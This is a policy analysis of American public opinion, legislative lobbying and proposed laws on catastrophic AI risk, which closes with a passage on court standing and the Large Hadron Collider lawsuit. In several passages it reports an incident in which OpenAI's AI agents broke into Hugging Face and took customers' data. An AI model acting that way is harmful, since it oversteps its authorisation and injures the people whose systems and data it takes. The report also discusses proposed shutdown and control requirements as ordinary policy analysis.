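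| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 US adults | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most worry | CBS News |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October | US adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high | The Pulse of NH |
| Reuters/Ipsos | October | US adults | Whether AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% say it could | Reuters |
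| AP-NORC | Before the midterms | US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast | Los Angeles Times |

The polls agree more closely than their headlines suggest. In Quinnipiac's sample, 38% gave the strongest answers, compared with 37% in Politico's (if "significant" counts as strong) and 33% in ABC's. Adding the milder answers brings Quinnipiac to 73% and Politico to 63%. The Reuters/Ipsos figure is in the same range, since people with either degree of worry can agree that something "could" happen. Roughly a third of American adults therefore seem to see an AI catastrophe as a serious prospect, and another quarter to a third think it is possible but are not very alarmed.

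The AP-NORC figure is a poor measure of that fear, since people can think AI is moving too fast because of layoffs or electricity bills. It also isn't evidence that alarm is growing. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, months before the Hugging Face break-in. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Excluding them raises its figure to 75%, which is more comparable with the AP-NORC figure because almost nobody in that poll was undecided.

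Wording matters just as much for remedies. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico offered only a pause or continued development, so people who preferred a slowdown had to choose one of those, and 48% chose the pause. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed by the communications firm Bryson Gillette opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. A senator could cite public support for a halt at 30%, 48% or 58%, depending on the poll.

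Experts who warn about loss of control are describing a danger that worries fewer people than misuse does. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS also found more people worried about misuse than about AI acting on its own, though a majority worried about each.

### A year of news and a flat figure

The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 62% had barely changed since August 2025. In that time, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. The figure has arguably been flat for longer. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

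The word "could" probably explains most of this. Someone who put the chance of a disaster at 1% in 2025 and puts it at 20% now will give the same answer both times. Most people who would ever agree that AI could get out of control already agreed before there was an incident, so few were left to change their answer after the news. Many people also missed the news. Most participants in Engagious' August focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face attack. And some of those who heard about AI risk also heard President Trump call the warnings a "hoax". In ABC's poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats.

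To detect a change in how likely people think a catastrophe is, a pollster would have to ask them for a likelihood several times, in the same words. Comparing answers to different questions can be misleading, even when the same pollster asks them. In May 2023, Quinnipiac found that 54% of Americans thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help (The Hill, *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, 2023). The 2026 figure of 73% is 19 points higher than the 54%, but people had to choose between threat and help in 2023, and only had to be concerned in 2026.

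Worry about work did increase. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. In the 2023 poll, only 24% of employed people were concerned that AI might replace them. By June 2026, 53% of Americans feared that it could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Reuters, 2026). The household question covers more jobs, so the fear has not necessarily doubled, but the change in wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

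Support for rules has probably grown as well. In August 2025, 68% of 4,446 adults wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). In September 2026, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The mention of slower development should have lowered support, but "independent safety standards" sounds less political than "government", so the 18-point difference is not a clean measure of the growth in support.

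Approval of the politicians who would write AI rules was low. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue. Pew Research Center (2026) had found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies.

Australians have also become more negative about AI. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% said AI's risks outweigh its benefits to society, up from 52% in 2024. That is a little higher than the 57% of Americans who told ABC that AI is bad for society, though the questions differ and neither is about catastrophe. The rise in Australia makes it harder to attribute Americans' views entirely to American politics.

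### What people put first

Extinction came last among the risks ABC asked about. Hacking of secure computer systems came first, with 73% calling the risk high, followed by the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and greater inequality (54%). People rated each risk separately, so the list shows how likely or serious each one seems, but not which one they want the government to deal with first.

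The best evidence on salience is a survey of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, a political magazine, ran from May 29 to June 3. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, reports that 27% of them thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of respondents thought extinction likely and did not name AI, only about 2% did both. So about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, almost the same share as among all respondents. The 7% is rough because of rounding, but it is hard to conclude from these numbers that believing in the danger makes people treat it as a political priority.

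The 27% may have meant what they said. The question gave no time frame, and a voter who expects extinction in two centuries has good reason to worry about rent first. If neither party has an AI policy she agrees with, ranking the issue first also gives her no reason to prefer one candidate over another. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, mentioned *The Terminator* but said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Frightening messages work better when they come with a remedy, which nobody had offered voters like Theusch.

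Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staffers in the spring. Of those surveyed, 6% expected AI and data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

### Forty-one votes on data centers

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that the measures ranged from outright bans and moratoriums to rules on zoning and permits. Cato, a libertarian think tank, opposes most new AI regulation and has a reason to play the results down, but both points call for caution in reading the votes as a national verdict.

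Opponents of AI data centers mostly cited household concerns. In March, Quinnipiac polled 1,397 adults and found that 65% opposed an AI data center in their community. They cited electricity costs (72%), water use (64%) and noise (41%), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that by late September nearly three-quarters of voters were opposed, including 55% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats. Some of that increase may be because the March poll covered all adults and the later figure covers only voters.

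Opposition to local data centers looks weaker when people can decline to take a side. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 1,330 adults a "neither" option in February and March. Thirty percent chose it, 49% opposed data centers in their area and 21% supported them. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed. The option therefore mainly drew people who didn't much care, who are also the most likely to skip a local measure at the bottom of a ballot.

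A ballot measure lets people act on an opinion that would not decide their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), based on exit polls, reports that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In a race for Congress, a voter weighs data centers against prices, immigration and the president, while a local measure lets her vote on data centers alone. She also gives up very little by voting no, because her chatbot works just as well if the company builds in another state. She mostly loses local tax revenue, and CBS's earlier polling found that more people expected data centers to help that revenue than to hurt it.

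No measure on November 3 asked voters about AI safety itself. A town can vote to keep out a building, but it can't protect itself from an AI system that escapes human control somewhere else. Global dangers can still go on a ballot, as in 1982, when Americans voted in state and local referendums on freezing nuclear weapons. Many people told pollsters they want AI safety standards, so a measure might well have passed, but the pollsters asked before anybody had paid for advertisements against those standards.

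Fear of AI may still have influenced the data center votes. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues otherwise, describing extinction fears and opposition to data centers as two distinct channels of opposition to the same thing. The leading reasons people gave Quinnipiac support this view, since none involves what the computers are for. But CBS found that voters who think AI will do more harm than good oppose local data centers, while those who think it will help society are more open to them. ABC also found that about two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centers anywhere in the country. Local water use and electricity bills don't explain opposition to distant data centers very well, unless people already dislike what the centers are for.

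The most likely explanation is that a general dislike of AI makes people more willing to believe the worst about a data center, and that bills and water then give them something specific to object to. This is a guess about motives that a correlation in an exit poll can't confirm. The 41 results also don't show how an average town would vote, because measures appear on ballots where people have already organized. Blocking a building is a weak way to reduce catastrophic risk, because companies can build elsewhere. Cato mentions that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centers in Malaysia.

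### AI in the race for Congress

Polls seem to conflict on how much AI and data centers mattered to voters in the midterms. Over half of voters told CBS's exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor in their vote. Cato cites 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. But it also cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% of the electorate called them the most important issue, and a Gallup poll that put them 10th of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. In several NBC exit polls it cites, AI came last.

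The apparent contradiction comes from the question, which let voters call any number of things a major factor. About nine in ten said government corruption was one, roughly the same share as for the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). By comparison, 55% is low. When voters had to pick a single issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

Before the election, nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac that they were more likely to support a candidate who favored stricter guardrails for AI. They were probably sincere, but their answers are weak evidence of how they would vote, because a committed Democrat could truthfully say "more likely" if their chance of voting for the Democrat rose from 98% to 99%.

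The Democrats Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centers a central part of their campaigns. Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, and those who called AI a crucial or major factor leaned Democratic too. These results don't show that the issue won votes, because Democrats were already more hostile to data centers and the same pattern would appear if nobody had changed their vote. Trump's approval rating was 38% in early exit polls, his party lost both chambers of Congress, and many Democrats who never mentioned data centers also won. Finding out whether the issue helped Brown would require comparing him with a similar candidate in a similar state who ignored it, and there are very few of those.

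AI companies and investors spent heavily on the same races. Birnbaum reported in March that AI billionaires, including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. Common Dreams (2026) later reported that super PACs tied to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on candidates of both parties. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The $55 million total combines groups tied to rival companies, which may want different laws.

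AI industry spending on elections seems to be unpopular. Common Dreams describes a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI super PACs. About three in five Republicans said the same. Around 85% were concerned about AI companies' election spending, compared with about 72% for AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. One of the survey's sponsors, Guardrails Action, campaigns for strict AI rules and so has an interest in these results. Its director concluded that candidates should seek the industry's support "at their own peril".

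That conclusion goes well beyond the survey. A poll tells every respondent who paid for the candidate, but most voters watching a television advertisement don't know or don't check. The exit polls also suggest that such a preference has little effect on votes, since most Republicans disliked data centers and voted Republican anyway. Win rates are also inconclusive. Donors tend to back likely winners, so a high win rate would not prove that the money worked, and a low one in a year this bad for Republicans might only reflect which party the money went to. A better test would be to mail a random selection of voters a letter naming the candidates the AI super PACs were supporting, and then compare turnout and results across precincts that did and didn't get the letter.

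## What gets a legislator's attention and support

Many voters consider AI when they choose a candidate, but very few rank it first, so a legislator who takes up catastrophic AI risk may gain little at the next election. Legislators also have to deal with taxes, hospitals and individual constituents' problems, such as a missing pension payment. Advocates have tried to overcome these obstacles with emails, private briefings and public statements, and the companies and politicians who resist new rules use much the same channels.

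### Small staffs and many subjects

García Martínez briefs British politicians for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she reports that MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of whom mostly handle constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. She found that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually because they had tried a chatbot for a task such as drafting a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones".

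Congressional offices have knowledge gaps too. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who met with at least five offices in December 2024 that were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not protect people at AI companies. In April 2025, a district office director asked the same advocate for material explaining what a data center is.

A legislator who understands the danger still needs something to do about it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that one parliamentarian stopped a briefing halfway through to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do". An MP can write to the operator when constituents complain about a bus route, but no single MP can do much about superintelligence. García Martínez therefore now raises possible next steps early in the conversation,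 such as questioning a minister, speaking in a debate, sponsoring an event or introducing a colleague. This fits the research on fear appeals, in which frightening messages worked better when they came with a remedy.

Legislators also have to defend their positions to colleagues, reporters and voters. García Martínez therefore prefers arguments they can repeat from memory, such as that AI is "grown, not built", since developers train it instead of programming it. A technical argument may persuade legislators in a meeting but be useless to them when they have to defend their position later.

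### An experiment on 7,300 offices

The best causal evidence on legislators and AI comes from a field experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). In late 2021, the two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of those in the United States. Each office received one of six emails at random. Some contained a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others contained expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also emphasized either economic and international competition or AI's ethical effects.

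Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar for state legislators that December. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices engaged with the control email. If 5% did, expert information would raise that to 6.4% and stories to 6.7%, or 14 and 17 more offices per thousand. The control rate could well be lower than 5%, since only about 2% of these offices answered a survey the same researchers emailed them in December 2021, though a survey takes more effort than a click.

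The six-point gap between stories and expertise means little, because on a 5% base it would be only the difference between 6.4% and 6.7%. With about 2,400 offices in each group, that is well inside the margin of error of about 1.4 points. Schiff and Schiff reasonably conclude that stories did as well as expertise, not better. They had expected expertise to have more of an advantage, because many governments respond to AI by hiring experts and setting up task forces.

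Emails about ethics attracted as much engagement as emails about competition, in both parties. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more. Offices in better-resourced legislatures also engaged more, which Schiff and Schiff acknowledge is a problem. Some legislatures meet for only a month a year, and these probably need outside information most but are harder to reach.

A click is weak evidence of support. An aide may have clicked out of curiosity, and some clicks may have come from security software that checks links automatically. The experiment also took place in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when an email about AI was a novelty in a statehouse. In 2026 such an email competes with many others. None of the stories that Schiff and Schiff describe concerned extinction or a loss of control. The finding most likely to carry over is that an advocate with a good true story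 loses nothing by leading with it. The experiment does not show that a story about a rogue AI system wins votes for a bill.

### 140 briefings in Britain

ControlAI has published the largest recent record of direct briefings. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 first briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 only to their staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. ControlAI asked them to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI. The first staffers and MPs who saw the text all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

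The wording makes signing easier than the prediction implied. The sentence about extinction reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority, which is a matter of record. Signers do endorse the claim that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They then ask the government to keep its earlier promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. As with the 2023 extinction statement, nobody has to give a probability, and the text doesn't mention the prohibition that ControlAI now wants. Even so, more than 100 politicians publicly signed a statement containing the word "extinction", which their colleagues had thought was off limits.

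García Martínez says the first ten or so signatures were the hardest, because early supporters had no colleagues to point to. From then until about 40 or 50 signatures, support grew steadily with the number of briefings. After that, supporters introduced her to other parliamentarians, meetings became easier to get, and more constituents used ControlAI's website to email their MPs. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised the threat from superintelligence in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium.

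Her two reports fit this account. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three, about 25, had signed. The next 70 or so briefings coincided with roughly 75 more signatures. But she also mentions other causes, including sexualized deepfakes, which made the harm from AI visible to MPs. Her pitch may also have improved. Some signers may have joined through a colleague or a constituent's email without a briefing, so dividing 100 by 126 would not give ControlAI's success rate.

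García Martínez found that a list of prominent signatories helped most at the start of a meeting. If she said on her own authority that AI could cause extinction, she would have to prove it. When she showed parliamentarians the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, they scanned the signatures, and some remarked on finding Bill Gates there. But in experiments on the general public, expert opinion was among the weakest arguments. This may be because politicians need reasons they can give to others, and citing Geoffrey Hinton protects an MP from ridicule even if it doesn't settle the MP's own doubts.

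Some parliamentarians objected that the chief executives were exaggerating the risks to attract investors. García Martínez answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had risked millions of dollars in shares to do so. Other parliamentarians assumed that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. García Martínez brought polls and recent newspaper articles to show that the public cared, and parliamentarians often asked to keep the articles.

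All of this evidence comes from a campaigner's report on her own campaign. Politicians who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI risk are probably more interested than those who ignore the invitation. García Martínez knows they are also polite, so she counts only actions such as a signature or an introduction. Still, the signers are about 6% of the roughly 1,700 members of those legislatures, and signing does not commit them to vote for anything.

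The largest weakness of ControlAI's evidence is the lack of a comparison group. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment that had one. Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, met about 75 legislators, and briefed each on four of the bills, chosen at random. He could then compare support for a bill between legislators who had heard the briefing and those who had not. The Niskanen Center's interview with Zelizer, *policymakers follow informed expertise*, introduces the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. ControlAI could create a similar comparison by choosing at random which MPs to approach first.

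### Whether public talk comes first

Constituents' emails helped ControlAI, and American politicians also say voters push them. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Politico that AI is consistently among the top issues when he talks to voters at home, "if not the top issue". AI ranks near the bottom in polls that ask people to choose among issues. The results may differ because the people who seek out a congressman are not a random sample of his district.

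*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested whether legislators' discussion of AI follows the public's. It used 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. An increase of one standard deviation in the public's weekly tweets was associated with a 22% rise in Congress's, or about 1.5 more tweets on an average of 6.7. An increase of one standard deviation in Congress's tweets was associated with a rise of only 2.4% in the public's. A second model, which allowed each group to respond one or two weeks later, also suggested that the public influenced Congress and not the reverse.

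The link varied by subject. It was 20% for tweets about innovation and the economy, about as strong as for AI overall. It was 13% for ethical concerns, which could have been chance, and 4% for international competition. Schiff concludes that the public has no special role in directing Congress to AI's ethical and social effects. However, the 13% could reflect a real but smaller influence. Members of Congress began to talk much more about international competition in these years, apparently without prompting from the public.

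People who add #AI to their tweets are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most voters, and Schiff warns that an outside event could have prompted both them and legislators at once. None of his categories isolated catastrophic risk. His results therefore can't settle whether public alarm moved Congress in 2026. Legislators wrote many new bills between August 2025 and October 2026, while the share of Americans who thought AI could get out of control hardly changed. This suggests that public alarm was not the main cause of the bills, although the survey question is a crude measure.

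### Congress before and after the Hugging Face attack

In April 2026, three months before the attack, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction" (Rep. Dave Min's office, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on his constituents. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's top Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put guardrails in place.

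Besides Crane's question, members asked about pornographic fakes, federal workers who paste sensitive data into chatbots, AI's energy use, and military systems that might refuse on moral grounds to use lethal force. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Members could easily raise the risk of catastrophe without having to act on it afterward.

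After July, legislators could cite an incident, and the proposals became specific. The table lists the main proposals under discussion in September, based on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

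| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Require audits of large AI developers; let the commerce secretary suspend work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk"; override state laws on AI development for three years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Require developers to be able to shut advanced systems down; let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
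| Stop Rogue AI Act | Reps. Gottheimer (D) and Lawler (R) | Tell the government's standards agency to write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| Testing program | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control |
| Superintelligence ban | Sen. Sanders (I) and Rep. Casar (D) | Permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence |
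| Senate draft | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Make companies design their products to prevent catastrophic risks; let the government seek to block unsafe models; override some state laws |

Judging by the dates, the attack seems to have drawn attention to ideas that already existed. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI said that the agents were its own, which is hardly enough time to write a bill and find a cosponsor. WLRN dates the Frontier Act to July, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June, before the attack. The Senate draft builds on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar first introduced in 2023. People with knowledge of the negotiations told the news site Semafor that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a large part of the motivation for the new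 version, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Advocates are in a much better position if they have a draft ready before an incident happens.

Legislators also began to ask about particular events. In September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, called the company's conduct "reckless", and said a Senate subcommittee would investigate. Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to a closed briefing with Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators. In December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about an affair with a suspected Chinese spy that could have helped advanced chips reach China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, argued that his conduct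 showed why Congress must regulate technology companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) recounts how the scandal became an argument for AI rules.

Most of this activity did not reach a vote. Senate Republicans didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15, the same week AI stocks fell worldwide after industry leaders called for a slowdown. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled and that no committee would act before the election. This was partly because the House had planned only one more week in Washington before November.

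### Lobbying, China and the charge of speculation

Several of the parliamentarians and staffers García Martínez met said technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear from an organization concerned with the risks. She also cites Mass_Driver's count of federal lobbyists in 2024, which was 126 for Amazon, 90 for Google's parent Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. The total of 299 overstates the effort spent on AI, because Amazon's lobbyists also work on taxes, shipping and labor law, but it is a better guide to how many people at these companies already know someone in each office.

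Industry lobbyists sometimes support regulation. On September 9 OpenAI emailed congressional offices to urge them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". A company might want this because it fears the technology, because a national rule is simpler than fifty state rules, or because it hopes to help write the rule. An industry may also support rules that protect its business. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate the algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial, and a trade group of bail insurers helped draft the bill. The algorithms threatened its members' business, since people released without bail don't need a bail bond.

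Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, makes the most common argument against federal limits. He said in September that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that the United States would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium. The argument is strong against a halt that binds only American companies, because Chinese developers would keep working. It is much weaker against independent tests or mandatory incident reports, which might delay a company without ending its lead. Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without harming the country's position in the race, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

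Johnson's trust in self-regulation is harder to defend. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to rivals that don't, so several chief executives have good reason to call for a slower pace together. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, proposed a middle course in which the industry designs its own rules and Congress then writes some of them into law, so that companies face consequences for breaking them.

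Opponents of regulation also call the danger speculative. Johnson thinks the fear of extinction is overstated, and President Trump called it a "hoax". A more careful skeptic, Robert Atkinson of the think tank ITIF, told the April roundtable, "I don't think it's going to kill us." Legislators have good reason to take this objection seriously, because working on a disaster that never comes would leave them less time to address harms that people already suffer.

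The same objection came up in Idaho, where the original bill required proof that the algorithms were free of racial bias. A defense lawyer called bias a "theoretical potential problem" and said the existing bail system was doing real harm. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, dropped the requirement for proof and asked only that the public be able to inspect the tools. The bill then passed unanimously. Inspection made sense whether or not the algorithms were biased, so supporters no longer had to win the argument about bias.

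Something similar is possible for AI. Atkinson himself wanted the government to "seriously fund AI safety research", because nobody understands well enough how the models work. A skeptic can support tests and incident reports because they would help show whether the warnings are justified, but has no reason to support a permanent ban. This limits the Idaho approach, because tests and reports may not be enough if the danger is as great as Christiano thinks.

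### Where the parties divide

Concern about AI was bipartisan in its early years. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states that began in December 2021. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than not too difficult to address.

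Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted lighter oversight or self-regulation. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support more AI expertise and capacity in government, and they ranked private companies much higher among the groups worth listening to. They were much less worried about police and military uses of AI.

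Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so a gap of less than about 18 points between the parties could easily be chance. The survey is therefore good evidence of the large disagreements between the parties but weak evidence of agreement. The 2% who answered may also have cared more about AI than their colleagues.

Jacobson and colleagues describe four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing area of policy it falls into. In 2021, Colorado's legislature debated AI in insurance pricing as a matter of racial discrimination, with insurers on one side and civil rights groups on the other, and voted along party lines. A year later, it restricted facial recognition in schools and policing with some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics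 had testified in favor, and few companies had objected. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they can't say how often these factors stop a bill from passing.

Extinction fits their description of a problem that neither party owns. Sanders appeared at the same event in September as Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and most of the proposals in Congress have sponsors from both parties. Disagreements have been mainly about policy tools, as the survey results would suggest. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes a light-touch law and refuses to let a weak federal standard override state laws. Some safety advocates dislike the Frontier Act for the same reason. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on weak measures can be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans hope to head off stronger rules and Democrats see a first step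 toward them.

Since the midterms, Democrats have also disagreed about which committee should handle AI. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a special committee to do it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel in the House to protect their own jurisdictions. Committee chairs have long fought over jurisdiction, and a danger that touches defense, commerce, energy and health gives many of them a claim.

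Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. If they all vote together, a bill needs four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes it, as he has suggested he would, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Cruz said in November that he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". If congressional Republicans resemble the state legislators in the survey, Democrats will win those votes more easily for required testing than for giving the government power to halt development.

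## When a court will hear a case about a feared catastrophe

Congress can ignore a warning indefinitely, but a judge has to rule on every case filed, even if only to say that it doesn't belong in that court. People who fear a catastrophe have come before judges as plaintiffs, as defendants who broke the law to prevent it, and through state attorneys general who sue on the public's behalf, but judges have seldom had to decide whether the catastrophe was likely.

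### What a private plaintiff has to show

The Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court reads as requiring plaintiffs to have a personal stake. Under the standard test of standing, set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the plaintiff must have suffered a concrete, personal injury or face one imminently. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a ruling must be likely to remedy it. A homeowner whose well a factory has poisoned easily meets this test, but a neighbor with clean water who thinks the factory is bad for the country does not.

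A court may hear a case about a feared catastrophe even if the catastrophe would hurt everyone. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over climate change because the rising sea was taking the state's own coastline, even though the sea was rising elsewhere too. Timing is a larger obstacle. Nobody can sue for damages after an extinction, so the plaintiff has to ask for an order that prevents it and must show that the harm is coming.

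Even a past injury may not be enough to get a court order against future harm. Los Angeles police officers choked Adolph Lyons unconscious after a traffic stop in 1976. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that he could seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. By the same reasoning, a customer whose data OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face might well have a federal claim over the data. But to get an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, the customer would have to show that the agents were likely to take their data again.

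### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. They feared it would create small black holes, strangelets, or magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole that might make ordinary matter decay in a runaway reaction. Wagner had earlier sued unsuccessfully to stop the collider at Brookhaven.

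The defendants were CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the machine or supplied its magnets. According to *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (2008), one plaintiff told the *New York Times* that the strategy focused on the American parties, and that he had added CERN to save money, without knowing whether it would show up.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of any "major federal action" that significantly affects the environment. Sancho and Wagner's main legal claim was that the agencies had never done this for the collider. They also invoked the European Union's precautionary principle, which guides officials on when to act against a danger that science has not settled. Even a complete victory on the first claim would only have made American agencies write a study and perhaps withhold their contribution until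 they finished it.

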